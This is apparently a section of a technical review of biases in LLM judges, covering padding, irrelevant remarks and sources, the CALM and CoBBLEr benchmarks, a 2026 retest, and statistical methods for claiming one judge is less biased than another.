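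This may also explain an apparent conflict with Soumik's results, where step-by-step analysis made most judges favour longer answers more strongly. His longer answers only elaborated on the shorter ones, so judges had no mistake to find and, with careful analysis, could easily find merits in the extra text. In Jayarao and colleagues' padding test, the questions had verifiable solutions and the padded answer was the worse one. Reasoning helps in that case because it can uncover the error. A developer should not expect reasoning to remove a preference for length between two equally correct answers.

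### Irrelevant material inside an answer

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) gives an example in which an irrelevant detail may have changed a model's answer. The model had to decide whether a toxicologist may testify about a cause of death after hearing the evidence in court, and it chose correctly. When the researchers added to one of the wrong options that "the person" practises karate regularly, the model got the question wrong. This is a single example, and a model that sometimes changes its answer when nothing is added could have done so here.

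Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested pointwise scoring more systematically in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They took 50 good answers and had GPT-4o write 11 altered versions of each, including one with irrelevant details. Six judges scored every version from 1 to 10. Almost every kind of alteration lowered the average score. For instance, GPT-4o gave the wordier answers an average of 8.78 and the originals 9.12.

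The researchers conclude that good judges are robust because they don't reward such additions. That is partly right, but the judges may still penalise the additions too much. To find out, a tester would have to check whether a correct answer with an irrelevant detail still beats a wrong answer without one.

Gao and colleagues kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9 points, but the answers with false citations later averaged 3.94 from the same model. Either the selection did not work as described or GPT-4o scored the same texts very differently the second time. The results for the other alterations also deserve some caution.

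### Comparing answers and scoring them

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, report that distracting features change 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. To create these features, they told a language model to rewrite one of the answers to sound more assertive, more complicated or more flattering without changing the facts. They call a judgment "distracted" if any feature outside the stated criterion sways it, but their figures measure the effect of style, not of irrelevant sentences.

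The 35% and 9% come from ordinary chatbot answers in MT-Bench. Four open judges, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, compared or scored the answers. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer and had the judges repeat the evaluation. Each judge changed 32% to 38% of its preferences when it compared answers in pairs, and 9% to 10% when its preferences were based on scores. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers used the probabilities of the possible verdicts, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

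The rewriting itself could explain some of the effect. The assertive, complicated and flattering versions changed almost identical shares of pairwise preferences, at 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. Three such different tones are unlikely to be equally persuasive, so the rewrites probably have something else in common. It could be the cleaner prose of a newer model, since many of the original answers came from weak models like LLaMA-13B. A rewrite in a neutral tone would have shown how much of the effect comes from rewriting alone.

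A second experiment is more convincing because it judged quality by objective criteria. The answers had to follow three rules about format, such as a set number of paragraphs, and the prompt told the judge to assess nothing else. When two answers followed all the rules, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing them directly, the same judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time and tended to prefer the answer with the added tone. When the weaker answer broke one or two rules but sounded assertive, the two larger judges often preferred it in direct comparisons but still gave the better answer a higher score.

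Yagubyan's judges likewise picked winners between answers with nearly equal scores. If a judge values answer A at 5.2 on the seven-point scale and answer B at 5.0, and a confident tone adds 0.3 to B, then B wins a direct comparison. If the judge instead scores in whole numbers, both answers get a 5 with or without the tone. The coarse scale makes the judge less sensitive to small distractions, but also to small differences in quality.

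Developers who want to rank similar answers can't always accept so many ties. Scoring answers separately seems safer where the criterion is clear-cut, as with format rules. Tripathi and colleagues didn't test stray remarks or irrelevant sources, so the same advantage may not extend to those cases.

### Irrelevant sources

Judges often have to check an answer against documents, for instance when a chatbot summarises search results. ContextualJudgeBench, a test set Salesforce researchers published in 2025, contains pairs of answers based on such documents. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% accuracy. However, the test doesn't compare results with and without irrelevant passages, so the errors may have causes other than irrelevant context.

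Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 judges whether users' requests were safe. Many of the requests contained recent slang or regional terms, and each came with a short note explaining the term. To test whether irrelevant notes distracted the judges, the researchers shuffled them, so that a judge might see a request with one slang word and the definition of another.

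On average, the irrelevant notes caused no notable drop in the judges' F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed unsafe requests and false alarms. The relevant notes raised F1 by an average of 0.06 for the requests with recent terms.

Individual verdicts did change, however, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The judges that changed the most verdicts when given the right notes also tended to change the most when given the wrong ones. Nemotron, a model trained for safety checks, changed the most verdicts in all four comparisons. This suggests a trade-off, since a judge that relies more on the supplied context may benefit more from good sources but also be easier to mislead with bad ones.

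Still, this test is easier than the task many judges have in practice. The notes were short, and the irrelevant note replaced the right one instead of appearing beside it. Neither study shows how well a judge finds one relevant passage among ten, or whether it accepts an answer that matches the wrong passage. Developers whose judges read search results need to test this, for example by adding a passage that is about a different question but matches a wrong answer.

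### Why judges get distracted

The best-supported explanation is that irrelevant material changes mainly the verdicts a judge was unsure of. Lukassen and colleagues used the probabilities from typed decision models to measure how sure a model was of each verdict before they added a cue. The cues reversed 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. Each additional 10 points of confidence roughly halved the odds of a change.

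These figures pool most of the study's tests. In results shown separately, an emotional tone or a citation in the better answer changed even confident verdicts. But the pattern fits much of the other evidence. Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, which the models presumably knew less about. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels about an answer's source or date shifted verdicts more on creative writing than on factual explanations. In both cases, the judge had less basis for a verdict apart from the cue.

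This explains which verdicts change but not why an irrelevant note affects them at all. The judge may treat any remark in its prompt as being there for a reason. Lukassen and colleagues found that notes about a person's identity changed no more verdicts than the neutral note about a software engineer, so the presence of a note seems to matter more than its content. This could also explain why judges tend to avoid the answer described as going hiking, if they treat an odd remark as a sign that something is wrong with the answer. No experiment has confirmed this explanation.

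Wang and colleagues propose that an irrelevant remark disrupts the judge's reasoning. Their evidence is one written record of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about where a pear was at the start of a story. The reasoning describes the sentence about hiking as seemingly unrelated, raises the possibility of a typo in the prompt, and ends with the wrong answer. That was the answer the remark mentioned, but DeepSeek-R1 tended to avoid the mentioned answer in their overall results, so the example can't explain the general pattern.

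A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence about what influenced it. The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* often changed their verdicts because of a label but didn't mention it in their explanations. Looking inside the model would be more direct. Xu and colleagues did this for seven kinds of bias, but did not include distraction.

Wang and colleagues also tried to test their suspicion that reasoning models prefer the later of two answers because the models' training texts usually end with the conclusion. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait… let me think about it" between the answers, DeepSeek's models favoured the later one more strongly, as predicted. The phrase counts as a distraction because it contains no evidence or instruction. But they didn't compare it with a phrase of the same length that doesn't sound like thinking, so any interruption between the two answers might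 have had the same effect.

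## What a claim of lower bias has to establish

When a developer says its judge is less biased than a commercial one, as Google did for FLAMe, it is making several claims at once. Any of them can be false while the others are true.

| Premise | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| The cue leaves the quality of the answers unchanged | Padding makes the better answer hard to follow, and a good judge rejects it |
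| Both judges saw the same items and equivalent prompts, in stated model versions | The commercial judge's figure comes from an older paper with other settings |
| The cue flips more verdicts than repetition does | The commercial judge is merely inconsistent |
| The difference between the judges exceeds chance | One judge passes a threshold that the other narrowly misses |
| The judge has not lost accuracy or valid responses | It has become stubborn, or refuses the difficult prompts |
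| The result holds for cues outside the judge's training | It has learned to recognise one style of padding |
| The difference is large enough to matter | The test has so many prompts that half a point is significant |

### Whether the cue is fair

The first premise is much easier to meet for a remark in the prompt than for padding, because padding requires rewriting the answer. Xu and colleagues used seven cues, including both kinds. Four came from fixed templates and left the original answer intact, but a language model had to write the other three, including the padding.

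Rewritten answers need checking, but the checks are often limited. For *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, two experts checked whether sampled rewrites contained the cue and whether the better answer was still better. They checked 100 examples from each of two sets, or about 14 per set for each of the seven kinds of rewriting. Even if all 14 padded pairs from a set passed, padding could still have changed which answer was better in a fifth of the padded pairs in the full set. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changed only spelling and punctuation, and acknowledges that nobody verified each altered text. Skipping that check requires only a mild assumption when the changes are typos, but a much stronger one when they add padding.

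A flawed cue can make the worse judge look less biased, even when both judges see the same cue. Suppose the padding actually spoils 10% of the better answers. A judge that detects the damage will change those verdicts, and will therefore look more biased than a judge that misses it and keeps them.

### CALM

CALM, the collection of tests from *Justice or Prejudice?*, covers twelve biases and became a common starting point for later work. It uses three sets of questions. For the fact-related set, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two correct answers to each of 500 maths and science questions, one less clear and coherent than the other. The alignment set has 439 questions from public preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The third set tests only whether judges favour an answer more when told it is a revision.

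For length bias, GPT-4 Turbo padded the worse answer in the fact-related set with redundant phrases. For distraction, the researchers added the remark about pasta to prompts from the alignment set, once about each assistant. Each judge also saw the original prompt twice. This gives two rates, where $y_i$ is the first verdict on item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the verdict on the altered prompt and $y'_i$ the verdict on the repeated one:

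$$\text{RR} = \text{share of items with } \hat{y}_i = y_i, \qquad \text{CR} = \text{share of items with } y'_i = y_i.$$

CALM reports the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) side by side but doesn't subtract one from the other. The excess in the table is CR − RR, in percentage points, calculated from CALM's figures.

| Judge | RR, padding | Excess, padding | RR, irrelevant remark | Excess, irrelevant remark |
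|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.2% | 4.7 | 87.8% | 3.7 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 8.3 | 81.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 2.1 | 79.0% | 13.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 88.4% | 11.0 | 78.5% | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 7.5 | 72.9% | 12.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.0% | 9.8 | 71.3% | 19.3 |

The subtraction changes some rankings. When the prompt contained the remark, GPT-4o kept 6 percentage points more of its verdicts than GPT-4 Turbo. Its excess is still slightly higher, because GPT-4 Turbo changed far more verdicts on repetition alone. CALM reports no confidence intervals or significance tests, so it is unclear which of these differences are real.

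### The October 2026 retest

Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's twelve tests on eight typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, and on seven language-model judges. Two of the seven, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also judges in CALM. The other five date from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts once and 972 original prompts twice.

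The researchers also fixed some weaknesses in CALM. Its released data always puts the better answer first, which would make a judge that favours the first position look accurate, so they shuffled the order. Most of the invented citations in CALM's file belonged to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up, so they generated new ones.

The most important change from CALM was to add padding and citations to the better answer as well as the worse one. CALM had padded only the worse answer, which detects a bias toward padding but not a bias against it.

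The retest also shows why both judges need the same test conditions. Both studies tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the same 439 questions in the distraction test. Its excess was 13.5 points in CALM and 5 in the retest. CALM ran its judges at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output partly random, while the retest ran GPT-4o at 0 and shuffled the answers. Nobody has tested which change caused the difference. But a developer who tested a new judge under the retest's conditions and compared it with CALM's figure for GPT-4o could report an improvement of about 8 points even if the new judge were exactly as easy to distract as GPT-4o.

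Equivalent prompts are harder to arrange when the judges work differently. All 15 judges got CALM's instruction, but the language models had to explain their verdicts, which the decision models could not do. Two of the language models always use hidden reasoning, and three don't let the user set the temperature. The retest therefore compares the two kinds of judge as people would use them, and can't isolate the reason for any difference between them. The layout of a request can also affect verdicts. Clef Flash, one of the decision models, kept 90% of its verdicts when the worse answer was padded, but 81% when the researchers moved the same text into separate fields for the question and each answer.

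### Bias beyond repetition

The main measure in the retest is the excess, $E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$, which is the share of verdicts that changed when the irrelevant material was added minus the share that changed when the judge saw the same prompt again. With the irrelevant remark added, Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, changed 7% of its verdicts and Qwen3.8-27B changed 10%. On the repeated prompt, Jev changed 2% and Qwen 9%. The excess is therefore 5 points for Jev and 1 point for Qwen. Nearly all of Qwen's changes were ordinary inconsistency, so Jev's lower change rate doesn't show that the remark affected it less.

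The same pattern held across the whole study. Six of the eight decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the alignment set, while the 2026 language models repeated 91% to 98%. The median decision model beat the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by raw robustness, but in only three by excess. (The twelfth test, in which the verdict should change, needs a different formula.) A developer of a very consistent judge could publish the raw comparison and claim lower bias, although most of the judge's advantage would come from consistency.

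Lukassen and colleagues prove that the excess never overstates the effect of a cue, as long as chance changes as many verdicts on the altered prompts as on the repeated ones. Let the cue change a share $q$ of verdicts, chance a share $r$, and both at once a share $s$. With only two possible verdicts, two changes cancel out, so the share of visible flips is $q + r - 2s$. Subtracting the flips from repetition gives

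$$E = q - 2s \le q.$$

For example, suppose the cue changes 20 verdicts in 100 and chance changes 10. About 2 of the chance changes will reverse changes caused by the cue, and the other 8 will be new flips. The judge therefore flips 26 verdicts, which is 16 more than the 10 from chance alone, instead of 20 more.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants to show that a judge *is* biased, but it is a problem for a claim of *lower* bias, because the excess understates the cue's effect on inconsistent judges. If the cue changes 18 verdicts of a perfectly consistent judge, that judge has an excess of 18 and looks worse than the judge in the example, which has an excess of 16, although the cue has less effect on it. If cue and chance act independently, dividing the excess by $2\,\text{CR} - 1$ corrects this, giving $16 / 0.8 = 20$ for the judge in the example. Lukassen and colleagues decided against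 the correction because cue and chance probably act on the same close calls and because the division magnifies noise. It would make little difference for most of their judges. Where two judges differ a lot in consistency, a developer should report both the corrected and uncorrected excess.

A positive excess can also arise by chance, which the researchers check with a permutation test. Each question in the distraction test yields three further verdicts after the first: one on the repeated prompt and two on prompts with a remark. If the remark has no effect, all three are just repetitions, and it shouldn't matter which of them carries the label "repeated". So a program reassigns that label at random within every question and recalculates the excess, 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles with an excess at least as large, in either direction, as the real one:

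$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : |\Delta^{(b)}| \ge |\Delta|\,\}}{10{,}000 + 1},$$

where $\Delta$ is the observed excess and $\Delta^{(b)}$ the excess in shuffle $b$. Shuffling within questions means that easy and hard questions never mix.

The decision models had a significant excess in 81 of 88 combinations of model and test, even after a correction for the number of tests, so significance alone would count almost all of them as biased. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, even a handful of changed verdicts is significant. The researchers therefore also set a smallest effect of interest, 5 verdicts in 100, and call an excess a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above that threshold. Only 43 of the 88 combinations met this rule.

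The rule has three possible outcomes. If the whole interval lies above 5, the judge has a bias. If the whole interval lies below 5, any bias is smaller than the margin. Otherwise the result is unclear. Solar Decide had a bias in three of twelve tests, the fewest of the eight decision models, but seven of its other results were unclear. It changed about one in ten verdicts on repeated prompts from the alignment set, and this noise widened its intervals. Comparing judges only by their number of biases would therefore favor Solar for its inconsistent verdicts.

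### Padding and irrelevant remarks in the retest

The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts with its 95% interval. Bold marks results that count as a bias by the five-point rule. Some intervals appear to end at exactly 5 only because of rounding.

| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev | 0 (0 to 0) | **9 (7 to 12)** | 5 (4 to 7) |
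| Kev | 0 (0 to 1) | **9 (7 to 12)** | 6 (5 to 8) |
| Tev1 | 1 (0 to 2) | 3 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 6) |
| Solar Decide | 6 (3 to 8) | 3 (1 to 5) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| D1 | 1 (0 to 3) | **14 (11 to 17)** | 3 (2 to 4) |
| Perplexity Decider | 1 (0 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 2 (1 to 3) |
| Clef | 1 (0 to 2) | 6 (4 to 8) | 1 (0 to 2) |
| Clef Flash | **10 (8 to 13)** | 6 (4 to 8) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| *Language models, 2024* | | | |
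| GPT-3.5 Turbo | **16 (12 to 19)** | 7 (4 to 10) | 4 (2 to 6) |
| GPT-4o | 2 (0 to 3) | 4 (2 to 6) | 5 (3 to 7) |
| *Language models, 2026* | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 (1 to 5) | **19 (15 to 22)** | 1 (−1 to 2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 (0 to 3) | **14 (11 to 17)** | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 (0 to 3) | **13 (10 to 16)** | **7 (5 to 10)** |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 (−1 to 1) | **10 (7 to 13)** | 1 (−2 to 4) |
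| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 (−1 to 2) | **17 (14 to 21)** | 4 (1 to 7) |

Irrelevant remarks had little effect on most judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only one the rule counts as biased, but the results don't establish that every other judge's bias is below the margin of 5 verdicts in 100. Among the decision models, only D1, Perplexity Decider and Clef have intervals clearly below it. The conclusion also depends on the margin. With a margin of 2 verdicts in 100, four of the eight decision models would count as distractible.

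In the two padding columns, the five 2026 language models show no bias when the worse answer is padded, as in CALM, but all five show a bias against padding when the better answer is padded. CALM's design could hardly have revealed this bias. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better answer 97% of the time before any padding, so a bias against padding in the worse answer could correct at most 3 wrong verdicts in 100. When the better answer is padded, the same bias can overturn any of the 97 correct verdicts. In that test, the median accuracy of the five judges fell from 97% to 85%, and that of GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 94% to 75%.

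GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, has the opposite preference and favors padded answers. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded, and rose to 95% when the better one was. The excess includes flips in both directions, so the 7-point excess in the second case mostly reflects wrong verdicts that became right because the padding happened to be on the better answer. A developer needs the change in accuracy as well as the excess to tell whether a judge favors or penalizes padding.

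Only three of the eight decision models had a bias against padding in the better answer, and their median accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%. The underlying language model alone doesn't explain the difference, because Perplexity Decider and Clef are both modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, and their excesses are 2 and 6 points against Qwen's 10. Having to compare two answers in writing may lead a judge to penalize wordiness, and decision models never write a comparison. The retest can't confirm that this explains the difference, because the decision models also had extra training and received requests in a different form.

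It is too early to conclude that decision models have less length bias. The two answers in this test are equally correct and differ mainly in clarity. In one example, the better answer works out the price of a pen in three plain sentences, and the padded version adds phrases such as "interestingly enough" and repeats the result. The other answer is chatty and sloppy, but shorter. CALM's instruction tells the judge to ignore length, but padding may also have removed some of the clarity that made the first answer better. A language model that switches to the other answer could be reacting to that loss, and a decision model that doesn't switch may have failed to detect it. Lukassen and colleagues had no people judge the padded pairs, so we don't know whether the first premise holds for the result on which the two groups differ most.

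### Testing the difference between two judges

By the five-point rule, Kev has a bias when the better answer is padded and Clef does not. That does not establish that Clef is less biased than Kev. Kev's excess is 9 points and Clef's is 6, and their intervals overlap. A claim that one judge is less biased than another needs a test of the difference between their excesses.

Suppose a developer pads one answer in each of 500 independent items. The commercial judge flips 40 verdicts (8%) and the developer's judge 25 (5%). What matters next is how often they flip on the same items:

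| | Developer's judge keeps its verdict | Developer's judge flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Commercial judge keeps its verdict** | 445 | 15 |
| **Commercial judge flips** | 30 | 10 |

The judges differ on 45 items, or 9%. The other 455 items say nothing about which judge is more robust. The difference in flip rates is $d = (30 - 15)/500 = 3$ percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 - 0.03^2}{500}} \approx 1.33 \text{ points}.$$

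The 95% interval is $3 \pm 1.96 \times 1.33$, or about 0.4 to 5.6 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. It usually gives a narrower interval because models tend to get the same items wrong, so part of the noise cancels out. If the developer had treated the two flip rates as coming from separate sets of items, the standard error would have been 1.56 points and the interval would have just included zero. Pairing is likely to help a lot in bias tests, since decision models and language models tended to flip on the same prompts in the retest.

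The interval relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. There are 500 here, but only the 45 disagreements carry information about the difference, so an exact test is a sensible check. If both judges were equally robust, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would have a probability of 0.036, which agrees with the interval.

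The developer can now say that its judge changes fewer verdicts than the commercial one on items like these, with this padding, but not that the difference is large, because the data are consistent with a true difference of either half a point or five points. Reporting "38% fewer flips" would describe the sample accurately but hide this uncertainty.

The flips also don't all reflect bias, because a judge can change its verdict when it sees the same prompt again. If the commercial judge does this on 4% of items and the developer's judge on 1%, padding adds 4 points to each judge's flip rate, and the developer's judge has no advantage. The comparison should therefore use the excess over repetition. For each item, the developer subtracts each judge's flip under repetition from its flip under padding, subtracts one judge's result from the other's, and calculates the interval from these 500 values.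 The interval will usually be wider than 0.4 to 5.6, because the repetitions add noise.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Bias tests often break this assumption by making several prompts from one question. In the retest, for instance, the identity notes produced 5,268 prompts from 439 questions. If a question is a close call, most of its versions may flip together, so they provide less information than the same number of separate questions. On three public tests, Miller found that standard errors that allow for such groups were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large as those that don't. In the example, a standard error only 15% larger would bring zero into the interval.

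The usual remedy is to resample whole questions with all their versions, as the retest did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of a question, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. It also runs the whole analysis on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Developers of judges could run the same check with little extra work. A procedure that finds a difference in bias between two samples from the same judge isn't fit to compare two different judges.

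*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows that a judge's lead can disappear under a stricter test. On one set of conversations, a Gemini model got significantly more pairs right than Jev (p = 0.032). But the pairs came from only 75 conversation turns. Gemini did better on 25 of them, Jev did better on 17, and they tied on 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Of the paper's 27 comparisons between Jev and other judges, eight were significant before correcting for the number of comparisons, and three were significant after. A developer who tests a judge for twelve biases and reports only the ones on which it did better needs the same correction.

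### Showing that two judges are about equal

Sometimes the developer wants to claim that its judge is *no more* biased than the commercial one, for instance because it is much cheaper. A non-significant difference does not establish this. With 50 items instead of 500, and judges that differ on 9% of them, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 8 points either way, so almost any pair of judges would show no significant difference.

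An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption of no difference. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The test assumes that the judges differ by at least that much, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between minus and plus the margin.

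In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. With a margin of 5 points, this does not establish that the judges are equivalent, because the commercial judge could be worse by slightly more than that. With a margin of 6 points it does, even though the ordinary test finds a significant difference, because the difference is probably real but small by that standard. The example also supports the one-sided claim that the developer's judge is not worse by 5 points, since even the low end of the interval has the commercial judge worse by 0.8 points.

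The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument* did, because the conclusion can depend on it. The right margin depends on how the judge will be used. Five flips in 100 may be tolerable when a judge ranks chatbots that are far apart in quality, but they matter more when it supplies rewards for training.

Small margins require large tests. The developer would need about 3,400 items to narrow the example's interval to one point either way. Sending each prompt several times and averaging the results can also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question coding test, where pairing alone can detect differences of about 8 points between typical models, and pairing plus averaging can detect differences of 2 to 4. Averaging removes only the randomness in a model's answers, so judges that already repeat nearly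 all their verdicts gain little from it and need more questions.

### Accuracy and missing verdicts

A judge that never changes its verdict passes every test of padding and distraction, so *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, such as new formatting or a paraphrase, with edits that should reverse it. CALM has one test of the second kind, in which GPT-4 Turbo replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense. In the retest, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react to 35 of 100 such answers beyond chance, Gemini 3.8 Flash to 10, and the other 2026 language models to between 2 and 7.

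The developer also has to show that accuracy on ordinary pairs has not fallen, which is again a claim that there is no difference. Suppose both judges get the same number of 500 items right but disagree on 10% of them. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is then about ±2.8 points, so the new judge could have lost almost as much accuracy as it gained in robustness.

Missing verdicts can also distort the comparison, because judges don't fail at random. In the retest, every judge returned a usable verdict on at least 97% of prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest rate of the language models, 98.1%, mostly because it refused role-play with sexual content. Two decision models, Tev1 and D1, sometimes gave both answers a probability of exactly 50%, and the researchers left those prompts out. Since a cue can push a verdict to 50%, this makes both models look slightly less biased than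 they are. Tev1 gave no verdict on 2.7% of prompts, which is nearly as large as the 3-point difference in the example.

A developer can handle missing verdicts by counting them in the way that most weakens its own claim. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* did something similar with 35 replies, all from one judge, that its program couldn't read. The paper counted them in a way that could not inflate the effect it reported.

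### Which cues the claim covers

A judge trained on padded answers may recognise that kind of padding and still overrate answers with another kind. The developer therefore needs to test the judge on padding from a different source, ideally written by a different model and in a different style.

Robustness to one cue is also weak evidence of robustness to others. Tev1 was among the decision models least affected by padding in the better answer and by a claimed majority. But when the prompt attributed the worse answer to a famous model, 21 in 100 of Tev1's verdicts changed beyond what chance would explain, more than for any other judge in the retest.

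Averaging over many cues doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which cues the tester includes. On CALM's nine tests in the retest, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, has a mean excess of about 9 points, and the median 2026 language model has about 7. Lukassen and colleagues added three tests: padding in the better answer, citations in the better answer and a neutral note about an assistant's profession. With these included, the order reverses, and GPT-4o has a mean of 8.7 while the median 2026 model has 9.7. A claim that one judge is less biased than another therefore needs to name the cues, because it can be true for one set and false for another.

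## The claims that FLAMe and REC are less biased than GPT-4

*Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) calls Google's FLAMe judges "significantly less biased" than GPT-4, based on average scores across six biases of 0.13 for FLAMe and 0.31 for GPT-4, where lower is better. FLAMe's score is only 0.03 better than GPT-4's on length and no better on distraction. The whole gap between the averages comes from two other biases, whose scores are the hardest to interpret.

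### How CoBBLEr works

The six tests come from CoBBLEr, which Koo, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023). They picked 50 questions, half from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and half from a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning. In the first version of the paper, 15 language models answered every question, which gives 105 pairs of answers per question and 5,250 in total. The same models acted as judges, and each saw every pair twice per test. A later version of the paper has 16 judges.

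The basic prompt contains the question, a reference answer and two answers labelled "System Star" and "System Square". The judge must pick the more coherent of the two, given the question and the reference. Koo and colleagues also tried allowing ties, but three of the judges then called 88% to 99% of the pairs a tie.

| Bias | What the test changes | What the score counts | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
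| Position | The answers swap places | Pairs in which the judge picks the same slot twice | 0.50 |
| Model names | Real names replace the aliases, and the answers swap places | The same | 0.50 |
| Self-preference | Nothing | How often the judge picks its own answer | 0.25 |
| Length | Nothing | How often the judge picks the longer answer | 0.50 |
| Claimed majority | A note that 85% of people prefer one answer, then the other | Pairs in which the judge follows the note twice | 0.25 |
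| Distraction | An irrelevant sentence about one system, then the other | Pairs in which the judge picks the mentioned system twice | 0.25 |

The irrelevant context is one of four sentences about the system: that it likes apples and oranges, can do a 60-second handstand, plays a lot of soccer and basketball, or has been all around Europe twice. None of these describes the answers, so they are a fair test of whether irrelevant context biases a judge.

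The length test is weaker, because it uses unedited answers and counts any departure from 50% as bias, regardless of the answers' quality. Koo and colleagues argue that quality probably doesn't explain the results, because all the models' answers scored about the same on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers. But a wrong answer can share most of its wording with the right one. GPT-4 picked the longer answer 56% of the time overall, but 71% of the time when large models wrote the answers and 46% when small models did. If large models use extra length well and small ones ramble, a good judge would show the same pattern.

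Koo and colleagues also exclude a pair from the length score if the judge picked the same slot in both orders, so judges are scored on different pairs. GPT-4 did this on 23% of pairs and FLAMe on 8%. If Google followed the same rule, GPT-4's length score comes from about 4,000 pairs and FLAMe's from about 4,800. The extra pairs in FLAMe's score are probably close calls, where length tends to have the most influence.

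Leaving pairs out also makes the gap between the judges look larger. Position bias pulls the share for the longer answer towards 50%, so including these pairs would make both judges look less biased. GPT-4's distance from 50% would fall from 6 points to $0.77 \times 6 = 4.6$, and FLAMe's from 3 points to $0.92 \times 3 = 2.8$. The gap would then be about 2 points instead of 3.

For some of the same tests, 75 online workers per test judged 750 prompts based on 25 of the questions, with three people judging each prompt. They picked the longer answer 52% of the time. They followed the claimed majority both times in 47% of pairs, and picked the system mentioned in the irrelevant sentence both times in 35%. Someone choosing at random would pick the mentioned system both times in only 25% of pairs, so the sentences about handstands and Europe apparently swayed some people.

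In a separate study, six people ranked 13 models' answers to every question. Koo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks. On average, agreement was 0.54 among the people and 0.44 between the people and the model judges.

### What a distraction score of zero means

FLAMe and GPT-4 both have a distraction score of 0.00. Koo and colleagues write that an unbiased judge should score about 0.25, which would make 0.00 a sign of bias against the mentioned system. But 0.25 is the score of a judge that flips a coin, since it has a one-half chance of picking the mentioned system each time. A judge that ignores the sentence and always prefers answer A picks the mentioned system only when the sentence is about A, so it never picks the mentioned system both times and scores 0.00.

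Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, reran CoBBLEr and wrote this out as a formula:

$$S = P(\text{picks A when the sentence is about A, and picks B when it is about B}).$$

They state that an unaffected judge scores 0. Koo and colleagues describe their own count only in words, so it is unclear whether their released code follows this rule exactly. It probably does, because counting each verdict separately would give a random judge a score of 0.50 instead of 0.25. In the human study, they also divided the number of biased cases by the number of different pairs, as the formula requires.

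Zero is therefore the best possible score, but judges with serious faults can also get it:

| Judge | Distraction score |
|---|---|
| Ignores the sentence and picks the better answer | 0 |
| Always picks the mentioned system | 1 |
| Always avoids the mentioned system | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer, with the order fixed | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.25 |

A judge that always avoids the mentioned system is as distracted as one that always picks it. Most of the judges Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid the answer said to be going hiking, so GPT-4 and FLAMe could plausibly have a similar tendency, but CoBBLEr can't detect it. A better score would also count the pairs in which the judge avoids the mentioned system twice, then subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated.

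### FLAMe's six scores

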